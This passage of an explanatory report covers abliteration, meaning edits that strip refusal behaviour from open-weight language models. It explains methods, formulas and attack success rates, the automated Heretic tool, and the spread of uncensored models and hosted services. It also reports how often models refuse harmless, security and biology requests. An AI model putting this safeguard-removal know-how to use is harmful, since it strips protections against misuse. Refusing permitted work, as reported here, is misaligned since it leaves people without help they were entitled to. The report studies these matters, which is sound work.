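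Restoring the rows' original lengths undoes a little of the edit, at least if "rows" means the rows of the matrix as written here. Stretching each row multiplies each entry of the output by its own factor, much like the gains in models that normalise their outputs. In the example, the first column of the edited matrix becomes about $(1.58, -2.24)$. Its component along $\hat r$ is $-0.84$, compared with 2 before editing and 0 after the plain edit. Stretching the columns instead would keep them at right angles to $\hat r$. The example exaggerates the problem because it has only two dimensions, and a real model has far more.

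Marshall and colleagues locate the fault in the zero point. As the previous section described, they remove the component along the direction and then add back the average harmless value. Their full formula also has a dial, $\alpha$:

$$x' = x - \hat r\,\hat r^{\mathsf T}x + \hat r\,\hat r^{\mathsf T}\mu + \alpha\, r ,$$

where $\mu$ is the harmless mean. At $\alpha = 0$ every prompt has the harmless average along $\hat r$, and at $\alpha = 1$ every prompt has the harmful average. The researchers call this affine because it allows for a constant term, whereas plain ablation treats zero as the natural resting value. They argue that typical activations often lie far from zero. On Llama-3 8B the dial worked well but imperfectly, with the best results slightly below zero and slightly above one. A more thorough method of erasing a concept did not improve on this and often made things worse.

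All of these interventions changed activations while the model ran. Building the correction into the weights is harder because it requires adding a constant. A matrix can only multiply its input, and many open-weight models lack a bias term in the matrices concerned. Projected abliteration avoids this problem because its direction is at right angles to the harmless mean. The harmless average along that direction is already zero, so no constant needs to be added back at the layer where the means were measured.

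### Protecting skills and style

Cristofano (2026), in *Surgical Refusal Ablation*, applies the same idea to a list of things worth keeping. He argues that the raw direction mixes refusal with logic, coding ability and features of style such as the grammar of negative commands. In Qwen3-VL-2B, a small Alibaba model, the raw direction had a cosine similarity of about −0.22 with a direction for logic and 0.18 with one for coding.

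To clean the direction, he first estimates a direction for each skill or style he wants to protect, using two short lists of prompts for each. He then looks for the combination of protected directions that comes closest to $r$, and subtracts it:

$$\hat w = \arg\min_{w}\; \lVert r - A w\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert w\rVert^2, \qquad \tilde r = r - A\hat w .$$

The columns of $A$ are the protected directions, $w$ sets how much of each to use, and the penalty $\lambda$ keeps those amounts small. With the harmless mean as the only protected direction and no penalty, this is the same as projected abliteration. The method then puts the prompts that the edited model still refuses back into the harmful set, recomputes the direction, and repeats.

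On five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, the cleaned edit left refusal rates of 0 to 2 percent. Standard ablation matched that on three of the models but left refusal rates of 42 percent on Qwen3-VL-8B and 12 percent on Ministral 14B. The edits differed more in KL divergence, measured on the next token after passages of ordinary text. On Qwen3-VL-4B, where both edits ended all refusals, the KL divergence was 2.088 for the standard edit and 0.044 for the cleaned one.

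However, the standard edit in this comparison looks weak. On four of the five models, its KL divergence exceeds Arditi and colleagues' limit of 0.1, although Cristofano measured it on a different kind of text. He also reports using 112 harmful prompts to find the direction and 112 to count refusals, so the test may not be independent.

It is also unclear how much the cleaning itself contributed. In one layer of Qwen3-VL-2B, his concept directions together explained only about 3.5 percent of the variance in the raw direction, so subtracting that part turns the direction by roughly 11 degrees. But KL divergence on that model fell 34-fold. A small turn could have such an effect if activations are very large along the part removed, but the repeated passes and the rule for setting the edit's strength may also account for some of the drop.

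Young describes a related variant that prevents the edit from changing the model's behaviour on protected inputs, a constraint borrowed from methods for editing facts in a model. He points out that this constraint may also block the refusal edit when harmful and harmless activations share directions.

### When a cleaner comparison failed

If the problem is an impure refusal direction, one remedy is to choose harmless prompts that match the harmful ones in topic. Harmful prompts about hacking differ from harmless prompts about cooking both in topic and in whether the model refuses them. Comparing hacking with defensive cybersecurity should remove the difference in topic and leave the difference in refusal.

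Petrov tested topic-matched harmless prompts on Qwen 3.5 2B, and they didn't work. He sorted 481 harmful prompts into nine categories and wrote harmless prompts on the same subject for each. For comparison, he computed directions against 400 general-purpose harmless prompts. He edited one layer at a time at five strengths and gave the model ten harmful prompts at each setting. Directions from the general-purpose prompts eliminated all ten refusals on six layers. With topic-matched prompts, the model refused at least nine of the ten at every setting.

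His explanation is that matching the topics made the difference between the means about ten times smaller, too small for the edit to have any effect. This explanation does not fit the standard formula, which scales the direction to length one before using it. A difference of $(0.3, 0.4)$ and one of $(3, 4)$ both give $\hat r = (0.6, 0.8)$, and so the same edit.

A small difference may also be a problem because an average over a limited number of prompts contains noise, which distorts the direction of a short vector more than that of a long one. Petrov had only about 50 harmful prompts per category. His evidence is weak, since he used ten test prompts per setting on one small model. That model uses an unusual kind of attention in about three quarters of its layers, and Petrov leaves open whether the result holds for ordinary transformers. Still, his finding counts against the assumption that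 a purer contrast must give a better edit.

### Removing several directions

Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of refusal directions with up to five dimensions in every model they tested. Within the Qwen 2.5 family, directions from high-dimensional cones worked better in larger models. The researchers suggest that wider residual streams leave more room for distinct refusal directions. The residual stream has 5,120 numbers per token in the 14-billion-parameter model, compared with 1,536 in the smallest.

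Even when a model has a cone of directions, removing several isn't necessarily better than removing one. The team studied this in one model, Gemma 2 2B, using directions that passed their stricter test of independence. The success rate rose with each extra direction they removed, but they had to remove four to beat a single difference-in-means direction. Removing several difference-in-means directions from different layers brought no improvement. The researchers trained all their directions towards the same target answers, which they note may have kept them from finding fully separate mechanisms.

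Piras, Mura and colleagues (2025), in *SOM Directions are Better than One*, start from the harmful prompts instead. Averaging all their activations hides any clusters among them. If half the harmful prompts in the running example lie near $(5, 1)$ and half near $(3, 5)$, their average is still $(4, 3)$, and difference-in-means still gives $(3, 4)$. Subtracting the harmless mean from each cluster's centre gives two directions, $(4, 2)$ and $(2, 6)$.

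To find such clusters, the researchers use a self-organising map, a small grid of points that spreads itself over a cloud of data. Training draws one activation $x$ at a time and moves the nearest grid point $w$ a little towards it, along with that point's neighbours on the grid:

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,\theta\,(x - w) .$$

The step size $\eta$ is small, and $\theta$ is largest for the nearest point and falls off for points further away on the grid. After thousands of steps, the points settle where the activations are dense. The researchers prove that a map with a single point ends up arbitrarily close to the overall average if the steps are small enough, so difference-in-means is the simplest case of their method. They use 16 points, giving 16 candidate directions, and run an automated search for the best combination of two to seven to remove.

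The table gives the attack success rates on HarmBench. The last column is the best result from removing two to seven directions.

| Model | One direction | Two directions | Best of two to seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0% | 7.5% | 59.1% |
| Llama-3 8B | 15.1% | 82.4% | 88.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 81.1% | 83.6% | 88.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 74.8% | 75.5% | 91.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 88.1% | 89.3% | 93.7% |
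| Qwen 2.5 7B | 78.0% | 89.3% | 96.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38.9% | 93.1% | 96.3% |
| Mistral 7B, trained to resist jailbreaks | 5.0% | 16.4% | 25.8% |

The gains are very large for Llama and Gemma and modest for most of the Qwen models. But the comparison favours the multi-directional edits, because each of them came from a search of 128 or 512 trials and the single direction did not. The single-direction results for Llama are also surprisingly poor. Arditi and colleagues had reported 22.6 percent for Llama-2 7B on the same benchmark, a result Piras and colleagues say they could not reproduce. On Llama-3 8B, the 2024 edit left only 15 percent of replies safe, though that test used different prompts and a different judge.

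Two other methods find several directions. Gabliteration, as Young summarises it, takes the difference between each harmful prompt's activations and the harmless ones, uses singular value decomposition to find the few directions that account for most of those differences, and projects these directions out of the weights. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) estimates a refusal subspace and compares removing one, three or five of its directions with removing directions found in other ways.

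On Qwen 2.5 7B, that method's success rate was 77 percent with one direction, 75 percent with three and 96 percent with five. On Qwen 3 1.7B, it was 73, 72 and 94 percent. Extra directions from the cone method and from a clustering method helped much less. With five directions, the cone method reached 72 percent and the clustering method 74 percent on the first model, compared with 65 percent for plain difference-in-means. On the second model, both reached 79 percent, compared with 80 percent for difference-in-means. The researchers also removed random directions as a control. Removing up to ten did not change refusals on Qwen 3 8B and 14B, but it raised the success rate on the smallest model from 22 to 45 percent, so gains on very small models may partly reflect general disruption.

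### Combining many directions into one

Evseev, Solodkin and colleagues (2026), in *WRDO*, agree that harmful prompts differ from one another, but they end up with a single direction per layer. Their method, weighted refusal direction optimisation, computes a separate direction $r_i$ for each harmful prompt, by subtracting the harmless mean from that prompt's activations and scaling the result to length one. It then adds these directions together with weights $w_i$ and rescales the sum:

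$$r(w) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, r_i}{\big\lVert \sum_i w_i\, r_i \big\rVert} .$$

Difference-in-means gives every prompt nearly the same weight. In this variant, an optimiser adjusts the prompt weights, edits the model with each resulting direction, and repeats this to make an automatic judge mark more of the answers as unsafe. One of the two optimisers also penalises changes to the model's answers to harmless prompts.

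On the 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model, the researchers scored the edits with three judges. At the lower of two strength settings, an edit with a plain difference-in-means direction succeeded on 11 to 44 percent of harmful prompts, depending on the judge, while the learned directions succeeded on 83 to 94 percent. At the higher strength, the plain direction reached 80 to 91 percent, closing most of the gap.

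The team also ran Heretic, which used the same kind of plain direction but searched for the best strength at each layer. It scored between 77 and 83 percent, so on this model, searching over strengths achieved most of what the learned weights did. This makes it harder to tell how much of the improvement in Piras and colleagues' table comes from using several directions and how much from searching.

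Success rates measured at high strength may be unreliable. When Evseev and colleagues gave all the prompts equal weights, two judges put the success rate at about 90 percent and the third put it at 0.2 percent.

### Whether several directions have to go

A model can have several refusal directions and still stop refusing when an edit removes only one. As the previous section noted, this may be because the model refuses only when the signals along all of them are present together. If any one signal were enough, the edit would have to remove them all. The cones that Wollschläger and colleagues found fit the first case, since removing any one direction in them stops refusals.

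An experiment showing that several directions must be removed would need to start by removing the best single direction, found with as much searching as the alternatives had. It would then need to show that refusals remain, that removing a further direction ends them, and that removing a random one instead does not. The experiments described above each meet some of these conditions. Remaining refusals alone would not be enough because, as Young points out, later layers can partly compensate for an edit, and a model that compensates strongly would keep refusing even if refusal had only one direction.

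Work on steering, which adds directions to the residual stream instead of removing them, supports the simpler view. Joad and colleagues found that adding any of their 11 directions had nearly the same effect. To find out why, they used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features from a large learned dictionary. Directions that looked quite different shared a core of refusal features, alongside a longer tail of features tied to particular styles or subjects.

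*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports something similar for refusals where the model lacks knowledge and refusals where it sees a danger. Adding either direction generally made the models refuse more of the prompts they had been accepting, strongly in Llama models and less in Gemma models. The reasons the models gave depended on which direction was added. Young also cites Wang and colleagues (2026), who found that safety refusals can be steered along one dimension, and a study of Llama-3 8B in which one dominant direction governed refusal and smaller ones, such as one linked to role-play, adjusted it.

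These results bear on abliteration only indirectly, because removing a direction may not stop refusal even if adding it causes refusal. Joad and colleagues also tested removal, and the choice of direction mattered a great deal. On a common pool of prompts that the models had refused, removing the direction computed from one set of safety prompts turned 12.5 percent of refusals into answers in Qwen, 14.1 percent in Llama 3 and 1.8 percent in Gemma 2. Removing one direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds of prompt raised those figures to 87.1, 69.5 and 81.1 percent.

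This was still a single direction, but it was estimated from a wider range of prompts. The result suggests that some failures blamed on using too few directions may come from estimating one direction from too narrow a set of prompts. The researchers make no claim about much larger models. Removing extra directions as a precaution also has a drawback, because each removal leaves the model with less of its representation space.

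### Editing without a direction

Arbitrary-rank ablation (ARA) edits weight matrices without first locating refusal in the residual stream. For each targeted matrix, an optimiser searches for a limited change that preserves the matrix's outputs on harmless prompts and moves its outputs on harmful prompts towards the harmless ones. The change can have a much higher rank than the original method's rank-one edit, so in principle it can remove any refusal mechanism that passes through those outputs, whether the mechanism involves one direction, several directions or a nonlinear structure.

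In the pull request, the developer reports that ordinary abliteration still works on older models but "tends to be woefully inadequate" on the latest ones, and that ARA does better on gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Young warns that ARA may fit too closely to the prompts it optimises on. His comparison was the first independent one across model generations, but it used a single ARA run per model.

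Even if ARA clearly outperformed the direction-based methods, that would not show how many directions refusal has. ARA differs from those methods in rank, in what it optimises and in the range of edits it searches, and any of these differences could explain a better result.

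## How tools, model hubs and hosted services spread edited models

In mid-2024, abliterating a model took some knowledge of residual streams and refusal directions. Two years later, a program could make the technical choices automatically. People who did not want to run the program could download one of thousands of already edited models or pay a company for access to one.

### From notebooks to automatic tools

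FailSpy's library and Labonne's tutorial, *Uncensor any LLM with abliteration*, made the researchers' method usable by hobbyists in 2024. The tutorial came with a notebook, a document that combines explanation with runnable code, so readers could carry out the edit step by step. They still had to choose a layer and a strength for the edit. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey by the security firm 10a Labs, describes the work before November 2025 as suited to people who understood a transformer's internals.

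Heretic, which Weidmann released in late 2025, automates those choices. WXXI News reports that it takes two lines of instructions and can finish in a few minutes. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that a laptop costing about $400 is enough, though such a laptop could only handle a small model.

Heretic quickly increased uploads of "uncensored" models, which 10a Labs defines as models whose refusals someone has deliberately removed by any method, including fine-tuning. The firm found no Heretic models on Hugging Face in October 2025 and 132 in November, more than half of that month's new uncensored models. People had uploaded about 89 new uncensored models a month over the previous 22 months, and they uploaded about 338 a month over the next four and a half months. These figures leave out copies.

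Heretic probably doesn't account for the whole rise. People used it to make 54 percent of new models in early 2026. If that share held throughout, they were making about 180 models a month with Heretic and about 155 in other ways, and the 155 alone is well above the old total of 89. Some of the 155 may be Heretic models too, since many uploaders don't say what they used. New base models or growing demand could also have raised the total.

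The number of people publishing uncensored models also grew, from roughly 640 to at least 1,055. About 49 percent of Heretic's users published only one model, compared with 69 to 75 percent of people who used fine-tuning.

Heretic had 17,800 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub by April 2026, according to *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb* (Orr, 2026), a blog post by a co-founder of Alice. A star is more like a bookmark than a sign that someone has used the program. Weidmann is preparing in case hubs take down abliterated models, and WXXI News reports that he wants the tool to stay available if they do. Anyone who still had the tool and the original weights could recreate a deleted model.

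### What the automatic search trades off

Heretic finds its edit settings by trial and error. In each trial it edits the model with a particular direction, set of layers and strength. It then counts how many harmful prompts the edited model still refuses, by looking for stock refusal phrases near the start of each reply. It also measures the KL divergence from the original model on the first token of the reply, as a rough sign of how much else the edit has changed. An optimiser uses the results so far to choose the next settings.

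The two goals conflict because a stronger edit usually removes more refusals and also disturbs more of the model's other behaviour. Suppose four trials gave these results (the numbers are invented):

| Trial | Refusals out of 100 | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0.02 |
| B | 8 | 0.09 |
| C | 5 | 0.60 |
| D | 12 | 0.30 |

Trial D is worse than B on both measures, so nobody has a reason to choose it. The choice among A, B and C depends on how much change to the model a person will accept for fewer refusals. In his comparison of model generations, Young gave each method 100 trials, rejected any result with a KL divergence above 0.1, and chose the remaining one with the fewest refusals. Someone following that rule would choose B, while someone who cared only about refusals would choose C, and they could then publish quite different models under nearly the same name.

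Both measurements take little compute, so running hundreds of trials is practical, but neither is exact. A phrase search can miss a refusal in unusual words, and a small change in the first token's probabilities doesn't rule out a larger change later in the answer. Young found that a low first-token KL divergence did not guarantee a small loss of capability.

### How many edited models there are

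WXXI News reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 abliterated models, compared with about 600 in 2024. It also cited research by the National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center (NCITE), a Nebraska consortium, that found abliterated models on Hugging Face now outnumber models stripped of their guardrails by other methods.

Other researchers have counted uncensored models of every kind. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) started from a small set of known examples and used machine learning on the links between models to find more, as described in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*. Sokhansanj (2025) studied the same subject in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, a peer-reviewed paper in *Future Internet*. 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for telltale words and had GPT-5 sort the 17,727 results.

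| Source | Number on Hugging Face | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| WXXI News | over 6,000 | abliterated models, May 2026 |
| Lin and colleagues | 11,598 | uncensored models, published August 2025 |
| Sokhansanj | 8,608 | safety-modified models, published October 2025 |
| 10a Labs | 3,471 originals and 8,164 compressed copies | uncensored models uploaded from January 2024 to early March 2026 |

Lin and colleagues counted 42 new uncensored models in April 2023 and 872 in March 2025. 10a Labs counted between 879 and 1,077 uploads a month at the peak, a year later. These figures don't form a trend, because the two teams evidently defined "uncensored" differently. 10a Labs discarded 30 percent of its search results as false hits, but no person checked GPT-5's sorting, and the firm did not estimate how many models it had missed or mislabelled. It also searched for models only on Hugging Face,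 so it missed private collections and other hubs, including Chinese ones.

NCITE's finding is consistent with the 10a Labs data for recent uploads, since Heretic alone produced more than half of the new originals in early 2026. The finding is harder to check for the whole period, because 21 percent of the originals have no indication of how refusals were removed.

### Copies, copiers and base models

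Most of the files that 10a Labs counted are copies. A model's weights usually come as 16-bit numbers, which take two bytes each, so an 8-billion-parameter model needs about 16 gigabytes of memory. Quantization stores each weight less precisely. At four bits per weight, the same model needs about 4 gigabytes, which many home computers have. People who quantize models often publish several versions of each one, in different sizes and file formats.

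10a Labs found an average of 2.4 compressed copies for every original. If the 6,000 abliterated models reported by WXXI News include copies in the same proportion, they come from fewer than 1,800 originals. But the ratio varies widely. Other people made about 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 originals, or roughly nine per original.

Only 24 percent of the producers of original edited models also publish copies. Copying is far more concentrated than production. Three accounts made 52 percent of all the compressed copies, while 61 percent of producers have published only one model. The largest of the three accounts takes requests from the public and has automated much of the work. 10a Labs saw no sign of coordination between the copiers and the people whose models they copy.

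10a Labs argues that this arrangement makes uncensored models hard to remove, because deleting an original leaves the copies in place. This is true of any model that someone has already copied, but the firm's best example is less conclusive. One of the three large copying accounts, with 936 compressed models, disappeared from Hugging Face after the firm had collected its data. The firm says that other copies of those models persist elsewhere, but doesn't say how many. It also points out that the concentration of copying in a few accounts makes that stage easier to disrupt than production.

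Western developers made 57 percent of the models that people uncensored or copied, and Chinese developers made 38 percent. Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen each account for roughly 30 percent of the total. The share of new uploads based on Chinese models rose from 1 percent in early 2024 to 55 percent in the second quarter of 2025, and has since stayed between 43 and 51 percent. 10a Labs attributes the rise to the wide use of Qwen among people who work with open weights, not to any preference for Chinese models. Models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which suit laptops and consumer graphics cards, make up 41 percent of the entries.

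### Downloads and use

The number of models on a hub doesn't measure how many people use them. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025) reports that, across the whole hub, 249 of 714,018 models accounted for 80 percent of downloads. Most models attract almost no interest, and there is no reason to expect edited ones to be different.

The uncensored models in Lin and colleagues' count averaged 15,461 downloads, but fewer than 8 percent had passed 10,000. A few very popular models raise the average. The tenth most downloaded, StarChat-β, had more than 2.5 million downloads, so the top ten together had at least 25 million, about a seventh of the total. StarChat-β dates from 2023, so it was not made with abliteration. Orr's claim that abliterated models have had "millions of downloads" is plausible, but his post does not explain how Alice counted them.

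Download counts are a rough measure of use. An automated system may fetch the same file many times, and a whole group can use one downloaded copy. Hugging Face publishes only a running total for each model, so the forecasting team had to record the totals daily to track changes. Neither the hub nor the developer can see whether anyone uses a model after downloading it.

It is unclear how popular compressed copies are. More than half of the models in Sokhansanj's study used a file format designed for home computers, yet the full-precision and 16-bit versions were downloaded most. Researchers and people who make copies may need the uncompressed files to work from. Many home users may also get compressed models through other registries, whose downloads Hugging Face does not count.

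10a Labs looked for more direct evidence of use on GitHub, where it found 1,643 applications that use, recommend or default to an uncensored model. General chatbots made up 37 percent, and cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs 16 percent each. The firm classed a quarter of the applications as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. Developers were creating about 30 such applications a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The increase began in mid-2025, before Heretic existed, and the firm links it to the growth of a registry that makes models easy to install. Nearly a third of the applications rely on a family of models by Eric Hartford, who became known for removing refusals through fine-tuning. The many Heretic models had therefore not yet had much visible effect on what developers built.

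### Hosted services

The largest open-weight models don't fit on home computers, even when heavily compressed. Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, would fill about 1.4 terabytes of memory at four bits per weight. The Combating Terrorism Center commentary calls this "a logistics barrier rather than a safety property", because a company with enough hardware can run an edited copy and let customers use it over the internet. The commentary reports that someone has already removed refusals from K3's predecessor, Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters.

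Companies were selling access to uncensored models before 2026. Venice.ai offers 144 models, many of them mainstream. It commissioned an uncensored model from Hartford, made with both fine-tuning and orthogonalization, and hobbyists then published 73 compressed copies of it. According to 10a Labs, Venice.ai also sells access to a model that someone had edited with Heretic.

Abliteration, a startup founded in Palo Alto in 2025 and named after the method, drew much more attention in September 2026, when it launched a version of GLM-5.3, a strong open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released the month before. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* reports that the startup used orthogonalization and advertises the result for offensive security work, red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and testing AI agents. Customers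 use it through a web browser or an API (a connection for other software), according to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, which cites TechCrunch's report. A co-founder told TechCrunch that the company wants defenders to "move as fast as possible" by modelling what attackers do.

The company claims, based on its own benchmark results, that everything except refusal carries over unchanged from the original model. Fame Systems' *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026), an unsigned trade article, notes that outsiders cannot verify that the company did the editing itself.

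A spokesperson told Gizmodo that the service's models will not write text describing child sexual abuse material or self-harm, and that they can't make images or video. Business customers can choose to add a moderation layer with their own rules and keep logs of use. SC Media reports that the company is working on preventing violence but gives no details.

Accounts of the company's position on identity checks differ slightly. SC Media says the company has not yet put robust verification in place, which suggests that it may do so. Fame Systems describes a more deliberate position, saying the company considers such checks a poor way to tell legitimate customers from abusive ones and warns that barriers to access could shut out smaller providers. For ordinary access, the company stores only operational metadata, not prompts or replies. This protects security researchers who send it confidential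 material, but it may also leave investigators without the records they need after someone abuses the service.

Hosting restores some of the control that is lost when people run edited models at home. The hosted service Abliteration can block a subject, change its model or cut off a customer, and it does not offer its edited weights for download. But it can't control GLM-5.3 itself, and other people have published their own edited versions. Its customers pay mainly for the hosting and business features.

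## Why people want models that do not refuse

Most of the arguments for edited models are older than abliteration. In May 2023, Eric Hartford, who was already removing refusals by fine-tuning, gave four reasons in *Uncensored Models* for wanting a model that doesn't refuse. First, open chat models had learned their refusals largely from ChatGPT's answers, so they passed on one American company's idea of what is acceptable, and he thinks every country, party and religion should be able to have a model that suits it. Second, refusals interfere with legitimate uses, such as writing a novel with murderers in it. Third, he thinks a program on his computer should do what he wants, as his toaster and his car do. Fourth, someone who wants to give a model different values needs an unrestricted one to build on, an approach he calls composable alignment.

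Hartford still thinks that public chatbots should resist questions about making bombs or methamphetamine. Labonne, writing a year later in *Uncensor any LLM with abliteration*, called refusals crucial for preventing misuse but complained that they make a model less flexible. He recommends his edited model to people who "don't need censorship".

Some of the practical complaints have much stronger evidence than others. Researchers have measured how often models refuse harmless questions and security work. For fiction, role-play and police use, the evidence is mainly remarks by a few users and experts. WXXI News calls this evidence anecdotal.

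### Harmless requests

XSTest, which Paul Röttger and colleagues published in 2023, was an early and widely used test of over-refusal. Its 250 safe prompts look dangerous, like a question about how to kill a Python process, which only means stopping a program. Llama 2 refused many of them, though fewer without Meta's cautious system prompt. OR-Bench, published in 2024, has 80,000 prompts generated by language models, including about 1,000 hard ones that several leading models of the time refused.

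Current closed models do well on XSTest but much worse on harder test sets. Jordan (2026, *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*) sent prompts from ten public test sets to six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and counted a response as a refusal only when two judge models agreed.

| Test | Share of harmless prompts refused, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| XSTest | 0.4–2.8% |
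| OR-Bench, hard set | 6.2–32.8% |
| FalseReject (2025) | 15.2–45.2% |

Ordinary users will meet refusals far less often than the lower rows suggest, because the builders of those sets looked for prompts that models get wrong. But Jordan logged requests blocked by a provider's filter outside the model separately from refusals, so the rates may understate how often users are blocked.

Jordan also tested 265 requests for something usable, such as instructions or a script, that a model sometimes answered and sometimes refused. When Jordan rewrote each as a request for an explanation of the same topic, the models answered 263 of them in every trial. A curious user could therefore avoid most of these refusals by asking for an explanation, but that would not help someone who needed the script itself.

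Other results support FailSpy's complaint that a barrier is a poor one if the right phrasing gets past it. Jordan asked models for a critical opinion about a class of real institutions. Claude Opus 5 gave one 29 percent of the time when asked directly, and 66 percent of the time after it had first declined a more extreme version of the same request. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 25 to 2 percent. The request was equally harmful whether or not it followed a refusal.

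Refusal rates on biology prompts vary widely between models. *RefusalBench* (2026) gave models identical biology research prompts and found refusal rates from 0.6 percent, for Llama 3.3 70B and two others, to 94.9 percent, for Kimi K2.6. Three models refused more than half of the prompts written as legitimate research requests. On the laboratory-procedure questions in *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), however, Claude Opus 5 and three GPT-5.6 models refused none of 1,490 attempts, and Gemini 3.6 Flash refused 7.1 percent. The two tests used different prompts and mostly different models, so their results don't contradict each other. They suggest that many biologists could avoid refusals by switching models instead of editing one.

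### Security work

Security specialists have the best-documented complaint. They have to handle the same code and vocabulary as attackers when they defend a computer system. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from 2024 on 2,390 prompts that student teams had typed while defending live systems in a sanctioned American competition. The models refused 12.2 percent of the prompts overall. They refused 43.8 percent of those about system hardening (closing off weaknesses before an attack) and 34.3 percent of those about malware analysis, but none about log analysis. The researchers work at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers. They counted vague, generic advice as refusal, which raises the figures.

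Telling the model that the work was authorised did not reduce refusals. Models refused 21.8 percent of prompts with a statement such as "I'm on the blue team" (the defenders), compared with 11.6 percent of prompts without one. When the researchers deleted the statements from those prompts and kept the tasks, the rate fell to 13.7 percent, so students adding such statements to more sensitive requests probably explains only a small part of the gap. The researchers suspect that models have learned to associate claims of authority with jailbreak attempts.

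During an attack in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to use hosted language models to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the models blocked the requests, which were full of real attack commands. Fortune (2026) names the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face's staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on their own machines, which also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company. Hugging Face says its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", but it advises other companies to have a capable model ready to run themselves before an incident. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* gives incident responders similar advice.

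Newer models still have this problem. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tested ten of them on 430 known vulnerabilities. For each vulnerability, it requested an analysis of the flaw, a proof of concept (code showing that the flaw can be triggered) and a working exploit. Security experts rated how close each proof of concept would bring an attacker to a usable weapon. The paper treated the analyses and the 157 less dangerous proofs of concept as safe, and everything else as risky.

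Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request, but they also refused between 28 and 62 percent of the safe ones. They refused every proof of concept, whatever its rating. Of the closed models' refusals, 99.5 percent came from the providers' filters or from an automatic switch to another model, rather than from the model declining in its own words. Abliteration has no effect on such filters.

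The three unedited open-weight models in the test, GLM 5.3, MiMo V2.6 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, each refused between zero and ten of 1,290 requests. They also solved more of the safe tasks than any closed model, 62 to 68 percent of those the researchers could check. They were nearly as successful on the risky tasks, so a security team using them would avoid refusals but have almost no safeguard. A team in Hugging Face's position needed only an open-weight model.

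Security teams that attack systems may need more than that. Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin wrote *Not All Refusals Are Equal* (2026) for the security company Cracken AI, which wanted a model for authorised offensive work, meaning break-ins that the system's owner has agreed to. Their starting model, Kimi K2, refused every harmful cybersecurity prompt in their test set. They say an agent without refusals can carry out much more of such an operation by itself. Refusals disrupt an agent more than a person, who can rephrase and try again. In the *CyberDualEval* tests, Claude Opus 4.8 used about 247,000 tokens on average before a refusal ended the task.

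### Simulating attackers

Some people want harmful output so that they can study it. Red teams need a model that will play the attacker, for example by writing scam messages to test a filter that should catch them. Schwartz, whose company Alice does this kind of testing, told NPR that models without guardrails are useful for catching bad actors and for security research. Hunter, who is otherwise worried about edited models, said that law enforcement may use a modified model to simulate possible terrorist attacks.

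Both are well informed, but neither remark shows how common the practice is, and Hunter may be describing a possibility more than a current use. In one documented case, NCITE itself demonstrated abliterated models to members of the US House of Representatives in April 2026 as a warning.

### Fiction, role-play and sexual content

Hartford's main example of a legitimate use is fiction. A novel like *Game of Thrones* contains rape, torture and murder, and he says many aligned models won't help write such scenes. He also defends erotic role-play as legal, whatever anyone thinks of it. One reader commented on the essay that its principled arguments were a cover for erotic role-play.

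Sexual content may well be a large part of the demand, but the evidence is thin. WXXI News found several accounts on X whose owners said they had used abliterated models to generate pornography. General chatbots were the largest group in the 10a Labs survey of GitHub applications, but the category doesn't show what people talk to them about. Hartford gives no count of how often models refuse requests for fiction.

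### Privacy and political censorship

Privacy is a strong reason to run a model at home, where nobody else sees the conversation and the model works without an internet connection. But an unedited model is just as private, as Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 showed, so privacy alone explains why people want open weights and not why they want edited ones. Someone who moves to a local model to discuss an illness or a legal problem may still find that it refuses, and then has a reason to want an edited one.

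Some people object to the political slant of a model's answers, and others to the political subjects it avoids. Hartford makes the first complaint about models trained on ChatGPT's answers, which he says lean towards American progressive views. The best-known example of the second involves a Chinese model, DeepSeek's R1. In February 2025 the search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of R1 that it had trained further to answer questions about topics censored in China. Perplexity used additional training because the original model often replied with the Chinese government's position instead of refusing. Abliteration only targets refusals, so it can leave one-sided answers in place.

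Hartford deleted both refusals and "biased answers" from the training data before fine-tuning. Another reader asked how he could identify bias without substituting his own. He did not reply in the comments. The question applies to anyone who offers a politically neutral model.

### Who decides

Weidmann considers the practical complaints secondary. He regards a language model as a system for processing and retrieving information, much like a search engine, and criminal use as a consequence of its being a tool. On this view, the company that makes the model has no more business vetting each question than a search company would. He says that letting a few companies set the limits creates a stifling intellectual climate that he doesn't want to work in.

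His other argument is that if only companies and governments have unrestricted models, that will "lock in power structure forever". Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching organisation fast.ai, makes a related argument in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He argues that strict licensing and surveillance of AI would concentrate power in unsustainable ways and could undo some of the social gains of the Enlightenment, though he grants that the balance between protecting society and letting it protect itself is delicate. Some investors have also supported the movement. 404 Media reports that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz funded open-source developers, including Hartford, because they often lack the resources to continue their projects.

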